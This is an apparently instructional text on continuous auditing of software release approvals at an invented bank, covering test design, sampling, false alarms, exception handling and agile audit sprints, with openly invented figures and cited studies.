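AT&T's auditors used another method that works for releases. They wrote equations for what should flow from one stage of billing to the next. For example, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. The bank could do the same with approved versions. In an invented example, if 12 approved versions were waiting on Monday, reviewers approved 40 more during the week, engineers withdrew 3, and 9 were still waiting the next Monday, then 40 should have gone live. If the log shows only 38 approved versions deployed, two are unaccounted for.

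### Indicators: the deployment-approval test

With the data in place, the auditors write the test. For each deployment, it runs as follows:

1. Take every production deployment from the log and attach the matching approval and test records, keeping deployments that have no match.
2. Look for approvals of the exact version that went live. If there are none, flag the approval as missing.
3. Set aside any approval by a person who wrote part of the change. If no others remain, flag the change as approved by its author.
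4. Take the earliest remaining approval. If it came after the deployment started, flag it as late.
5. Look for the required software tests of the same version. If any is missing, failed or finished after the deployment started, flag the deployment.

In the first step, the script needs a left join, which keeps every row from the first table, here the table of deployments. It is easy to use an inner join by mistake, since that is the most common type. An inner join keeps only rows that match in both tables, so it would drop every deployment without an approval, and the auditors would see no violations.

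The table applies the test to six invented deployments on one day.

| Version | Author | Approval | Tests passed | Deployed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a41 | Ana | Ben, 10:05 | 10:20 | 10:40 | No flag |
| b07 | Ben | None | 11:10 | 11:30 | Approval missing |
| c19 | Chen | Ana, 14:50 | 13:55 | 14:10 | Approval late |
| d33 | Dara | Dara, 15:00 | 15:05 | 15:20 | Approved by author |
| e52 | Ana | Ben, 16:00, for version e51 | 16:10 | 16:30 | Approval missing |
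| f18 | Chen | Ben, 17:00 | None | 17:15 | Tests missing |

Ben approved version e51, Ana then edited the code, and the pipeline deployed the edited version, e52. A script that matched approvals to the project name instead of the exact version would have wrongly passed e52.

Matching approved changes to deployed ones can be difficult in practice. Some tools give code a new version number when they merge it into the main product, so auditors need a way to link the approved version to the deployed one. One deployment may contain a dozen changes by different people, and each change needs its own approval. If one system records local time and another universal time, an approval can appear hours early or late. The IIA advises auditors to check their assumptions with the application's programmers, who are likely to know about such quirks.

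The auditors also need answers to questions that the bank's written policy may leave open, such as whether returning to last week's version needs a new approval, or how long engineers have to get approval if they can release an emergency fix first. A human auditor could decide each case on its merits, but a script needs a rule. Alles, Tostes and colleagues (2006) predict in *Continuous auditing* that automation will force auditors to analyze and redesign their procedures for reasons like this, much as companies had to adapt their processes to business software. The auditors should ask management to clarify the policy rather than invent an answer in the code.

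The same paper notes that testing transactions and testing controls become hard to separate. At the bank, each deployment record is also evidence about the pipeline. One missing approval in 10,000 may be a slip if engineers follow the approval rule by habit. But if the pipeline is supposed to block every unapproved release, a single missing approval shows that the block can be bypassed, unless the flag is a false alarm. The auditors should find out how, even if that release did no harm.

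Once the basic test works, auditors can add others that use the same records. In an IIA case study, auditors looked for risky manual accounting entries, such as those posted on holidays, posted by former employees, or apparently split to stay under an approval limit. The bank could look for deployments made from a former employee's account or during a release freeze, and for large changes split into pieces small enough to qualify for a lighter review.

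AT&T's experience suggests starting with few tests. The first system its auditors monitored was changing rapidly, so the team installed basic measurements and added to them as the auditors used the tool. Vasarhelyi found that the necessary knowledge was spread among far more experts than the team had expected, and concluded that this kind of audit probably costs more to start than a traditional one but goes deeper. Most companies also lacked the data to set good alarm limits in advance. The approval rule needs no such limits, since the test only checks whether an approval exists.

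### Sampling or testing every record

Auditors traditionally test a sample because reading every record by hand takes too long. Suppose that the bank made 10,000 deployments across all its systems in a year and that 50 were unauthorized (both invented figures). The chance that one randomly chosen deployment was authorized is 9,950 in 10,000, or 0.995. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains at least one unauthorized deployment is therefore about

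1 − 0.995^25 = 0.12

An auditor would miss the problem about 88 percent of the time. The auditor would need a sample of about 580 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At 15 minutes each (also an invented figure), that would take 145 hours, and the sample would contain only about three of the 50.

A script can test all 10,000 deployments and find all 50 unauthorized changes, provided that the log records them. If engineers made ten of those changes directly on production servers, without a log entry, the script would find at most 40. A sample drawn from the same log would miss those ten too, so the completeness checks matter for both methods. They may matter more for the full test, because a board told that every deployment was tested may conclude that nothing was missed.

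Sampling remains useful for checking what the script cannot test. For example, an approval passes every step of the automated test even if the reviewer did not read the code. An auditor who picks 25 approvals, reads the changes and asks the reviewers what they checked may discover that reviewers approve changes without reading them at certain times, such as Friday afternoons. The full test can help choose the sample. A reviewer who approved a 2,000-line change within a minute of receiving it is a better person to interview than one picked at random.

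### Baselines and the effect of frequent changes

The deployment test shows whether engineers followed the rule, but auditors also want to know whether the pipeline still enforces it. They can examine the pipeline's settings once, confirm that it blocks unapproved releases, and save those settings as a baseline to compare with later ones. Under the IIA's method, auditors who find a difference then establish whether the change was authorized and appropriate.

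Comparing settings with a baseline can give an earlier warning than testing deployments. The IIA observes that IT controls often deteriorate before errors appear in the data. If an engineer removes the approval requirement on Tuesday and nobody deploys without approval until Friday, the settings check can detect the problem three days before a test of deployments could. Walker describes the same technique for network equipment, where a script downloads firewall and router settings, compares them with a baseline and notifies the auditor and the network manager of any difference.

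Baselines can also save work. The PCAOB's standard on financial controls, AS 2201, lets external auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control without repeating it, which auditors call benchmarking. The main conditions are that the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since the last test, and that the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and auditors continue to test them. The rationale is that automated controls are not prone to human error, so if nothing has changed, the control should still work.

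Toshkoff and Sacramone (2022), in *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, describe benchmarking as one way companies try to work more efficiently and spend less on compliance. Internal auditors are not bound by the PCAOB's rules, but they can use the same reasoning. At the bank, benchmarking would cover the pipeline's block on unapproved releases, but not the human reviewers' work.

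The PCAOB considers benchmarking best suited to stable applications with few changes, and even for these, auditors must establish a new baseline from time to time. Suppose that one in 100 of the bank's 40 weekly app releases changed the approval block or something it depends on (an invented rate). Such changes would occur about 21 times a year, or once every two and a half weeks, so an annual baseline would usually be out of date within a month.

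It can also be hard to tell whether the control has changed. The block may depend on the pipeline's code, a list of people allowed to approve, a list of exempt projects and a shared library that another team maintains. Adding a project to the exempt list changes the control without changing the pipeline's code. AS 2201 makes a similar point about automated calculations, which can depend on settings and tables outside the program, such as interest rate tables.

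An external auditor who benchmarks an accounting program relies on the company's change controls as evidence that nobody altered the program improperly. Applying this reasoning to the approval block in a release pipeline would be circular, because the block is itself one of the change controls. If it failed, the records meant to show that nobody changed it may be unreliable too. The bank's auditors therefore need separate evidence, such as their own daily copy of the settings.

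Auditors can still use baselines when releases are frequent if they narrow what they compare. They can list everything the approval block depends on, compute one hash for the whole list every night and ignore releases that don't change the hash. When the hash changes, a script can try to deploy an unapproved change in a test environment that uses the same settings. If the pipeline blocks the attempt and the change to the settings was authorized, the new settings can become the baseline. A person should still review changes that widen an exemption or add approvers, because the pipeline could block the test deployment but let other unapproved changes through.

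### Compliance rules written as code

Engineers can write the approval rule as a program that the pipeline runs before each release. The pipeline does not deploy a version that lacks a valid approval or a passed test. This practice, known as compliance as code or policy as code, replaces an instruction that people might forget with an automatic check.

Writing the rule as code also gives auditors better evidence about the control's design. A written policy might require "an appropriate person" to approve each release, which teams could interpret differently, but code has to specify who qualifies. Auditors can read the code, run it on test releases with known correct results, and see who changed it, when and with whose approval. The file containing the rule naturally belongs in the baseline.

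The weak point is control over the file, because an engineer who can edit the rule and approve the edit can remove the requirement, release a change and restore the requirement an hour later. The bank should therefore have someone outside the release team approve changes to the rule. The auditors should keep every version of the file, because a nightly comparison of settings would miss a change reversed within the day. They should also look at exemptions, which tend to accumulate because teams with urgent releases ask for them and nobody removes them afterwards.

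Engineers may offer to let internal audit reuse their code for its own test. That would save time, but any mistake in the rule would appear in both places. If the engineers' program compares account names instead of people, an author with two accounts could approve their own change, and an audit script built on the same code would also miss it. It is safer for the auditors to write their test from the bank's policy, separately from the engineers, and investigate every deployment for which the two programs give different results. The auditors' version can be much simpler because it doesn't have to run in seconds or block deployments.

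Some requirements are hard to test automatically. A program can check that a reviewer has completed a security course, but not whether the reviewer was competent to judge a particular change. A company that tries to put its whole policy into code may replace the hard requirements with easier ones that a computer can measure.

### Reporting the results

In the last step, the auditors decide who receives the results, how often and in how much detail. The IIA lists options ranging from files in a shared folder to email alerts and dashboards. It suggests detailed, prompt results for operational teams and summaries of trends for the board. At the bank, the head of engineering might get a list of flagged deployments each morning, while the audit committee gets quarterly totals.

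Test results often lead to no change because nobody has to act on them, so each finding here also needs an owner and a completion date. For the approval rule, checking whether a fix worked takes almost no work, since the same script runs again the next night.

A broken test can also produce a clean result. If the data feed fails, the script has no deployments to examine and produces an empty list of exceptions, just as it would if every deployment had complied. Every report should therefore state how many deployments the script tested and how many the auditors expected based on the completeness checks. If the script tested all 8 of 8 expected deployments and found no exceptions, that is evidence that the rule is working, but if it tested 0 of 8, the feed needs repair.

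## Handling exceptions and reporting them

An exception is an event or record that an automated test flags as departing from the rule. In the invented deployments above, the script flagged version c19 because Ana approved it at 14:50, 40 minutes after it went live. An auditor could handle the flag in six steps:

1. Confirm the record. The auditor checks the original entries and whether the two systems' clocks agree. If Ana really approved the change at 13:50, the flag is false, and the auditor notes the reason and closes it.
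2. Find the cause. Suppose the flag is true, and the pipeline let the release through because someone had added Chen's project to the exempt list two months earlier.
3. Rate the severity. One late approval may have done no harm, but every release from that project in those two months could have skipped approval. The rating should reflect what the gap allowed as well as what happened.
4. Assign an owner. This should be the manager who controls the exempt list, since Chen can't change it.
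5. Fix the problem. The manager removes the exemption, and engineers review any unapproved changes that are already live.
6. Retest. The auditor tries an unapproved release in a test environment, then watches the nightly results for that project.

The IIA recommends looking for the root cause in a control's design, its execution or both, so that the problem does not recur. It also suggests that management's plan include an indicator to compare before and after the fix. Here, that could be the share of the project's releases that had prior approval.

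Owners can easily ignore an email. *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, draws on interviews about how companies raise alarms. One interviewee used service desk tickets, which hold someone accountable for acting on each exception. The article also identifies alarms that lack context for their recipients as a key barrier to this kind of monitoring. A ticket for c19 should therefore include the rule, the two times and what the owner has to do.

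### Exceptions and findings

The IIA defines a finding as the determination that a gap exists between an activity's criteria (what should happen) and its condition (what does happen). A script can produce an exception, but a finding requires an auditor's judgment. For example, the late approval of c19 is an exception, while the finding is that the pipeline doesn't enforce approval for exempt projects. That finding could be based on one exception or on 30.

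Auditors can report a finding without any exceptions if a control is badly designed but nobody has used the gap yet. Many exceptions are false alarms and never lead to a finding.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the bank makes 10,000 changes a month across all its systems, and 20 of them are improper. A test catches 95 percent of the improper changes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. (All these figures are invented.) Each month the test produces

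0.95 × 20 = 19 true exceptions

0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 false exceptions

Only about 9 percent of the 219 flags are true. Reviewing them all at half an hour each takes about 109 hours, most of one auditor's working month. The test is fairly accurate, but proper changes outnumber improper ones 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on proper changes produces far more flags than the real problems do.

Catching every improper change would add only one true exception a month. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.2 percent would help much more, because it would leave about 20 false exceptions. About half of all flags would then be true, and the review would take about 20 hours.

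False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags when the control works better. If only 5 changes a month were improper, the original test would still produce about 200 false alarms, and only about one flag in 43 would point to an improper change. The IIA expects the review workload to fall as companies improve their controls and auditors refine their tests. In this example, the better control would remove only 14 of the 219 flags, so nearly all the reduction in workload would have to come from a better test.

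The auditors in the Siemens pilot faced the same problem. Alles and colleagues describe preventing "alarm floods" as a critical task, and they arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to people in the relevant role. *Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance* (Perols and Murthy, 2011) reports that the team also made it easy to turn whole groups of controls on and off, and warns that ignoring exceptions can lose valuable information.

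### Reducing false alarms, and what it costs

The best remedy is to correct mistakes in the test. Suppose that 120 of the 200 false exceptions come from one tool that records approvals in local time. An auditor who groups flags by cause can investigate these together and correct the time zone once, which saves 60 hours a month. Rerunning the corrected test on all 120 keeps the auditor from dismissing a change that really was approved late.

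Other remedies make auditors miss more real problems. One, where a test produces a score, is to raise the threshold at which auditors investigate. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, tried this at Sweden's government pension agency, where employers often fail to report that someone has left a job. The researchers had records on 131,039 people, and 6,538 of the records (about 5 percent) contained an error that someone had later corrected. They trained a machine learning model to estimate the probability that each record was wrong and tested it on records not used in training. The flag counts in the table are calculated from the study's rates.

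| Threshold | Records flagged | Share of flags that were known errors | Share of known errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | 17,600 | 26% | 30% |
| 20% | 9,300 | 36% | 49% |
| 30% | 3,600 | 53% | 71% |
| 50% | 1,600 | 73% | 82% |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 50 percent would cut the review work by about nine-tenths, but the auditors would miss 82 percent of the known errors instead of 30 percent. The true figures are uncertain because the known errors were probably only a fraction of the total. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had corrected.

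This method probably wouldn't suit the bank's approval test. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 known errors and an error rate above 1 percent, and advise against the method when the rate is below 0.5 percent or business processes change rapidly. The bank's rate is 0.2 percent. At 20 improper changes a month, the bank would need more than four years to collect 1,000 examples, and engineers would change the pipeline many times in that period.

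Auditors can also require two signals before they investigate. Suppose a second test, such as one for unusually fast approvals, also flags 80 percent of the true exceptions and 10 percent of the false ones. The bank's auditors would then have about 15 true exceptions and 20 false ones to review, which would take 18 hours instead of 109. But they would miss about five improper changes a month instead of one.

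Perols and Murthy propose a more elaborate way to combine signals. In their example, software flags purchase order 1015 because it exceeds a limit and lacks a supervisor's approval. The system links this exception to the people and processes involved and adds facts such as the number of violations in the past week and whether this one happened on a weekend. Statistical models estimate the probability that the approval process is ineffective, and a final step combines their estimates into one judgment about the purchasing system. Perols and Murthy did not build the system, and some of its models would have to learn from past cases in which people knew whether the controls had worked. Combining exceptions could also hide a serious one among many minor ones. To reduce missed cases, Perols and Murthy suggest keeping the raw exceptions for manual review, but this would bring back some of the work.

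Another approach is to sort unusual records into types. Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system*, use separate layers for unusual transactions, violations of internal controls and departures from normal business behavior. Their work follows *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* by Kogan, Alles and colleagues (2014). Yoon's team report that the three layers made audits of a construction company's journal entries more effective and efficient. According to Svanberg and colleagues, they also found that analyzing totals instead of single records can make an audit less effective. For example, an overpayment and an underpayment of $1,000 cancel out in a total, so neither produces a flag.

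### Ranking what remains

If auditors still have too many exceptions, they can review the most suspicious first. Svanberg and colleagues describe a 2013 doctoral thesis by Hussein Issa in which auditors give each exception a suspicion score based on the rule it breaks. Issa and Kogan (2014) applied ranking to auditors' own work in *A predictive ordered logistic regression model as a tool for quality review*. Using past data from a multinational consumer products company, they built a model to predict how internal auditors and managers would rate the risk of each control. They ranked the ratings that differed from the predictions, which helped reviewers concentrate on the more problematic audits.

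Svanberg and colleagues also report on a 2020 study by Rozario and Issa, who worked with a US county's internal auditors to find duplicate payments. Only seven of the 6,980 suspicious payments were true errors. If the auditors ranked the payments and checked the top 800, they could expect to find four of the errors, compared with less than one on average in a random sample of the same size. The other three would still go undetected.

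Auditors can check a sample of the low-ranked exceptions for errors they are missing, but this works poorly when errors are rare. In the county's case, a random sample of 100 from the remaining 6,180 payments would have about a 5 percent chance of including any of the three errors. For the bank's approval rule, auditors should use the ranking to set the order of review but still review every exception, since a single unapproved release can reveal a way around the block.

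Confirmed cases can also improve the tests. *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing* proposes using software to look for patterns in confirmed misstatements, then revising the rules or writing new ones. This could help auditors find errors that the current rules miss, but each new rule could produce false alarms.

### Tracking risk over time: the journal-voucher case

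Auditors need more than one exception to tell whether risk is rising. To track risk in manual accounting entries (journal vouchers), the auditors in the IIA's case study first asked managers how the process worked, what reports existed and where local practice differed. They then built a database that recorded each voucher's warning signs, such as missing documents or posting after the cut-off date, and its effect on profit, revenue, expenses and cash. From these records, auditors can calculate how many vouchers look suspicious and how much money is at risk.

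They analyzed the data in four ways:

- They placed ten countries on a grid by their percentage of manual vouchers and the size of their account balances, and asked the countries that did well to share their practices.
- They looked for clusters of vouchers that combined several risky features, such as large amounts, holiday postings and year-end dates.
- They compared the digits in the amounts with Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of the numbers in many kinds of data begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. Invented amounts, or many amounts just below an approval limit, can disturb this pattern. One country's figures looked abnormal.
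- They used regression to identify countries where the total value of manual vouchers was out of line with the account balances.

An outlier warrants investigation but does not prove an error. A country might post many manual vouchers because it has just bought another company. The IIA does not report how many outliers proved to be errors, so the case shows how the method works but not how accurate it is.

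Auditors can see how a risk changes by repeating the same measurements. In an invented example, one country's manual vouchers rise from 4 percent of all entries in the first quarter to 5, 7 and then 10 percent in the next three, and auditors investigate only above 12 percent. No quarter crosses the limit, but staff are posting a growing share of entries by hand, and auditors should find out why before the figure reaches 12 percent.

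Small changes may be due to chance. If the bank's true exceptions average 19 a month and occur independently, the count will be between about 11 and 27 in about 95% of months. A rise from 19 to 24 is therefore weak evidence that engineers have become less careful. Auditors should mark on the chart when they change a test, because a higher threshold reduces the number of exceptions even if the control is no better.

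### Who receives the results, and when

The auditor should tell the engineering team at once about any live change that appears to be unapproved. Waiting for a full review could leave a faulty change in front of customers, so the auditor can send the alert marked as unconfirmed. Less urgent exceptions can wait until an auditor has confirmed them. If someone seems to have bypassed the control deliberately, the auditor should go to the chief audit executive first, because alerting the team could give that person time to alter the records.

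Senior managers need a weekly summary of confirmed exceptions, flags awaiting review, recurring causes and overdue fixes. It should separate confirmed exceptions from raw flags, because a report of "219 violations" in the example would exaggerate the problem more than tenfold. Auditors who work in sprints can discuss the details with managers at the review that ends each sprint.

The board can receive a quarterly report with the auditors' conclusion on each major control, the trend and any serious findings still open. It should hear immediately if a control against severe harm has failed, or if managers refuse to fix a serious problem.

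### Why a dashboard is not an audit conclusion

In the IIA's case study, the results automatically fed dashboards for the auditors and, later, for managers. This avoided duplicate work, but an auditor still has to judge whether the measurements cover the right risks, whether the records are complete and how much the exceptions matter.

Suppose the bank's dashboard shows that 99.8 percent of changes had prior approval. The remaining 0.2 percent could be harmless clerical errors, or one engineer could have changed the payment code 19 times without review. Because the dashboard updates automatically, a director may also rely on numbers that no auditor has examined.

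A conclusion should therefore state its date, its scope and the conditions under which it expires. For the invented bank, it might read:

> On July 6, 2026, internal audit concluded that the approval control over production changes was effective from June 1 to June 30, except for projects on the exempt list. Internal audit tested all 10,000 changes in the deployment log and confirmed that 19 went live without valid approval, all from exempt projects. The test misses about one improper change in 20. Internal audit did not assess the quality of reviewers' work. This conclusion expires on September 30, or earlier if engineers replace the approval tool, anyone adds a project to the exempt list, or the nightly test does not run for three days in a row.

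The expiry conditions cover the things the control depends on. If a conclusion expired with every release, it would be useless at a company that makes 10,000 changes a month. With only an end date, it could remain in force after the approval tool it describes had been replaced. When an expiry condition occurs, the control may still work, but the board no longer has a current opinion on it, so the dashboard should show "no current conclusion" beside the control until an auditor has examined it again.

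## Running an audit engagement in sprints

When a conclusion about a control expires, auditors have to examine the control again. In agile auditing, they do this in sprints. At the end of each sprint, they discuss their results with the people they are auditing and decide what to test next.

### From software teams to audit teams

The method comes from the Agile Manifesto, which a group of software developers published in 2001. *Internal Audits That Create Stakeholder Value* (Bell, 2023) explains that the developers valued people over processes, working software over thorough documentation, customer collaboration over contract negotiation, and responding to change over sticking to a plan. Auditors have to adapt some of these values because they need records to show how they reached a conclusion. It is also less clear who their customer is, since they work with the department they are auditing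 but report to the board.

Agile auditors usually borrow their routines from Scrum, a set of rules for teamwork that the US developers Jeff Sutherland and Ken Schwaber codified in the 1990s. According to *Agile Internal Auditing* (Wilhelm, 2021), the first documented use of Scrum for internal audit work began in March 2015 at Suva, a Swiss accident insurer. A case study of the Singaporean bank DBS followed in 2017.

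Consultancies took up the idea at about the same time. Deloitte first discussed it in 2016, ran pilots in 2017 and began selling it to clients in 2018, according to its *Agile Internal Audit four years on* (2021). In Deloitte's 2018 survey of chief audit executives, 14 percent used agile methods.

In *Agile Audit*, Alexiou (2017) proposed a simpler change, letting planning and fieldwork overlap. Many audit departments did not let auditors request any data until they had finished the test plan, so auditors planned detailed tests of data they had never seen. Under Alexiou's proposal, they could request a sample on the first day and plan the remaining tests while waiting for the rest of the data. This requires no sprints or special meetings, and it may account for much of the time agile audits save.

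### The parts of a sprint

Suppose a payments company releases changes to its payment software 20 times a week. Its chief audit executive gives three auditors six weeks to find out whether a bad change could send customers' money to the wrong place. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

The auditors start with a backlog, a ranked list of the work they might do. The first item is whether a second engineer approves every release. The next items are access to the production system, how quickly engineers can reverse a faulty release, and updates to a payment library from an outside vendor. The auditors do not write detailed tests for the whole list yet, because early results may change the order. Deloitte's *Embracing an Agile audit methodology for enhanced efficiency* describes a retailer whose auditors were uneasy about starting before they had listed every risk and control. About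 six weeks in, they decided that making a complete list would have meant spending time on unimportant risks.

Auditors can write each item as a user story, a sentence that identifies who needs something, what they need and why. For example, an item might be "As the audit committee, we need to know whether one engineer can change payment code alone, so that we can judge the risk of fraud." The reason helps the auditors decide what to leave out, because a test that would not change the committee's view of the risk can wait.

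The team also agrees on a definition of done, the conditions work must meet before anyone calls it finished. For the approval question, the auditors might require that a script compare every release with its approval, an auditor investigate every exception, and a supervisor review the records. Without this definition, an auditor could call the work finished once the script had run.

Each day the auditors hold a short meeting, often standing up, about what they did yesterday, what they will do today and what is in their way. If an auditor mentions that the security team has not released the access logs, the lead auditor can call that team the same morning. In a traditional engagement, the lead might not hear of the delay until the next progress meeting.

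On the last day of the sprint, the auditors present their results to the engineering managers in a sprint review. The engineers can correct mistakes and start on repairs. The auditors then hold a retrospective among themselves to discuss how they worked. If they lost four days waiting for logs, they might decide to request all data on the first day of the next sprint. The sprint ends on its fixed date even if some work is unfinished. In The IIA's *Agile Auditing*, the team returns that work to the backlog and ranks it again.

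Scrum also assigns two roles. The product owner ranks the backlog and is accountable for the result, and the Scrum master runs the process and removes obstacles. In KPMG's *Agile Internal Audit*, a guide from another large accounting firm, the head of internal audit is the product owner. The Scrum master may come from another department, but it should not be the one under audit. Wilhelm found that most obstacles come from outside the audit function, where an ordinary auditor serving as Scrum master has little power to remove them.

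### Six weeks at a payments company

In the first sprint, the auditors test approvals for the previous 12 weeks, using a script like the one for the invented bank. Of the 240 releases, 228 have a valid approval in the release pipeline. The 12 without one are the only emergency releases in the period. The auditors also read 20 randomly chosen approved changes to check whether the reviewers did their job, and find no problems.

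At the first review, the auditors report 12 releases with no approval on record and mark the result as unconfirmed. The engineering manager replies that engineers approve emergency changes in a chat channel. The auditors had planned to test production access and the reversal of faulty releases in the second sprint. They keep the access test but replace the reversal test with a closer look at emergency releases.

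In the second sprint, the chat records show that a second engineer approved nine of the 12 emergency changes before release. The auditors find no approval for the other three. While reading the records, they discover that all 12 releases skipped an automated test that stops the software from refunding the same payment twice. They find no problems in the access test. Among another 20 approved changes, they find one that the reviewer had barely read.

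The second review therefore corrects the first result and adds a more serious one. Engineers start adding the missing test to the emergency process, and the auditors change their plan again to find out whether the gap cost anyone money.

In the third sprint, the auditors compare refunds with the original payments and find that two of the emergency releases caused 340 duplicate refunds, totaling $27,000. They try to send a deliberately faulty change through the repaired emergency process in a test environment, and the pipeline blocks it. They also test how engineers reverse faulty releases. In a final batch of 20 reviews, they find two more careless ones.

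| Sprint | Tests in the first plan | Tests the auditors carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approvals | Approvals |
| 2 | Production access; reversing faulty releases | Production access; emergency releases |
| 3 | Vendor's library updates | Duplicate refunds; repaired emergency process; reversing faulty releases |

The auditors never reach the vendor's library. They have to say so in their final report, and the chief audit executive has to decide whether the library needs its own engagement.

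On a traditional schedule with the same initial plan, the auditors might have reported 12 missing approvals and learned about the chat channel only when the manager responded to the draft report. They could still have found the duplicate refunds, but they would probably have needed more time or a second engagement.

### What the meetings cost

If each daily meeting lasts 15 minutes, and planning and review take each auditor four hours per sprint, the three auditors spend

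3 × 30 days × 0.25 hours = 22.5 hours in daily meetings

3 × 3 sprints × 4 hours = 36 hours in planning and review

The meetings take 58.5 person-hours, or about 8 percent of the 720 hours the team has at eight hours a day. With one-week sprints and the same four hours per sprint, they would take 94.5 hours, or 13 percent. Traditional teams hold meetings too, so the additional time is less than these figures.

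The auditors could recover the time they spend in meetings by dropping tests that turn out to be unimportant. If the vendor tests would have taken 80 hours, dropping them saves more time than the meetings take. But if the library still needs an audit, the company has only postponed those 80 hours.

The figures also exclude the time spent dividing the work into tasks. The auditors in Wilhelm's case study found that very small tasks took a lot of preparation, and some felt pressured by them. The daily meetings were less useful when the auditors were working on unrelated subjects. Such meetings are easier to justify when everyone is working on the same engagement and one person's result affects another's test.

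Some engagements gain little from working in sprints. Alexiou gives the example of an audit that consists mainly of a questionnaire about a new business, covering topics such as its legal position and systems. The auditors have to decide on the questions before they can send them out, so planning can't overlap much with fieldwork. Sprints also eliminate less waiting if all the data is available and everyone can meet at once.

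### What the Standards still require

The *Global Internal Audit Standards* allow auditors to work in sprints. The IIA recognizes that the steps of an engagement may overlap and repeat, and that auditors may keep assessing risks throughout. Even when a team organizes its own work, the chief audit executive or a supervisor must guide the auditors, verify that they complete the work program (the list of audit procedures), and confirm that the records support the findings and conclusions. Someone must also keep evidence of this supervision.

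The guidance on supervision also has the supervisor approve the work program during planning, which can seem to require a complete plan before fieldwork. Deloitte's *Agility in the new Internal Audit Standards* describes a client that solved this by changing its audit handbook so that the supervisor approves the tasks at the start of each sprint instead of one plan for the whole engagement. At the payments company, these approvals would record who agreed to put off the vendor tests. The auditors must also tell management promptly when the objectives, scope or timing change.

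A sprint can end before the auditors have enough evidence to reach a conclusion. If the chat records had arrived on the last day of the second sprint, the auditors should have carried the question of how many releases had approval into the next sprint rather than guess.

Agile guides differ on how much auditors should write down. KPMG says auditors must document their work adequately, but suggests they might record only the findings and leave out tests that do not contribute to the final results. Alexiou wants auditors to record tests that found nothing as well, because these provide assurance. Alexiou's rule is safer. The conclusion that production access is sound rests entirely on a test with no findings, and without a record of that test, a supervisor could not tell whether anyone had done it.

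An agile audit still needs a final conclusion in addition to its sprint reports. In its summary of agile auditing, the IIA describes the final report as an accumulation of the sprint reports. At the payments company, just adding them together would give the board two different counts of unapproved releases, so the auditors have to reconcile the reports and form a single opinion. They might conclude that the approval control worked for normal releases, apart from some careless reviews, but was ineffective for emergency releases during the 12 weeks.

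### When later sprints overturn early findings

A manager who read only the first report might have disciplined engineers for 12 supposedly unapproved releases, nine of which had approval. The report also focused on approvals, although the missing test was the larger problem. Wilhelm's auditors had to weigh reporting quickly against waiting to link related findings from different parts of an audit. Reporting too often could also confuse the people they were auditing and lead to arguments that more evidence would have prevented.

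Auditors can reduce this risk by marking early results as provisional, as they would an urgent alert, and stating what evidence could change them. When they withdraw a result, they should tell everyone who received it. The IIA requires this for significant errors in final reports, and it makes sense for sprint reports too, because managers may already have acted on the results.

An early result can also be too reassuring. KPMG lets the team stop after any sprint if it has enough evidence to answer the question it started with. Suppose that reviewers were careless with 11 of the 228 approved releases, about 5 percent. The chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of them is

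217/228 × 216/227 × … × 198/209 ≈ 0.36

The auditors would therefore have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no problem in the first sprint, and if they stopped there, they would miss it. If they always read all 60 planned changes, the chance of missing it would fall to about 3 percent.

Auditors should set the sample size needed for a clean conclusion before they see any results. One confirmed unapproved release is enough to report a failure, but it does not show how often the control fails. Agile audit teams usually test the riskiest areas first, so the failure rate in the first sprint may be higher than the rate for the whole company.

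### Evidence on speed and quality

There seems to be no published controlled study of whether sprints make internal audits faster or better. Wilhelm described the academic research on agile auditing as very thin and knew of only one earlier case study, on DBS.

Wilhelm's own case is an anonymous Swiss financial company with 4,000 employees and six people in internal audit. The auditors adopted Scrum for all their work in March 2015, after a two-day course. By June 2016, they had worked out by trial and error how to divide the annual plan into manageable tasks. They had previously worked mostly alone, and under Scrum they shared more knowledge and could see more of one another's work. But the audits were often not much quicker, because the auditors still had to wait for data and for the people they were auditing.

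The chief audit executive who had introduced Scrum then left. The successor preferred a leaner, more standardized process and ended Scrum in 2018. Collaboration declined, and auditors had to follow detailed checklists and explain any deviation. The new executive also replaced the annual plan, which the company had kept during the Scrum years, with a half-yearly one, so auditors did their work sooner after the risk assessment it was based on.

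The study rests on two interviews, of 90 and 76 minutes, and does not measure audit time or the quality of findings. Wilhelm is also an internal auditor and acknowledges having personal convictions about the case. The study is still useful because it covers a team that gave up the method, an outcome that consultants' success stories usually leave out. Wilhelm concluded that the preferences of the two chief audit executives, and their ability to overcome resistance, mattered most in both changes.

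The three cases in KPMG's guide are all self-reported. A global bank describes daily meetings and a "market place" every two weeks, where teams discuss the next sprints and how their audits depend on one another, but it gives no figures for speed or quality. DBS reports that its auditors found more risks, and more severe ones, after adopting agile methods. It gives no numbers either, and the increase could have come from better audits, more risk at the bank or a change in how auditors rated their findings.

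An international insurer reports that its audits used to take two to three months and that each sprint now takes two weeks, including discussion of the issues. Each sprint covers only part of an audit, so an engagement with five sprints would take ten weeks, about as long as before. The comparison supports the insurer's claim that managers hear about problems sooner, but not that the whole audit is shorter.

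The largest survey, from Deloitte's 2021 report, covers 181 organizations. The 45 percent it lists as "considering or using" agile auditing includes 19 percent that were only considering it. The other 26 percent, about 47 organizations, were testing it, introducing it or using it throughout the audit function. Most users reported several benefits, and those with strong support from leaders reported an average of 7.1 kinds of benefit, compared with 4.4 for the rest. The survey didn't measure the size of these benefits, and respondents were judging a method they had chosen. Organizations with strong support from leaders may also have larger budgets or better staff, which could explain some of the difference.

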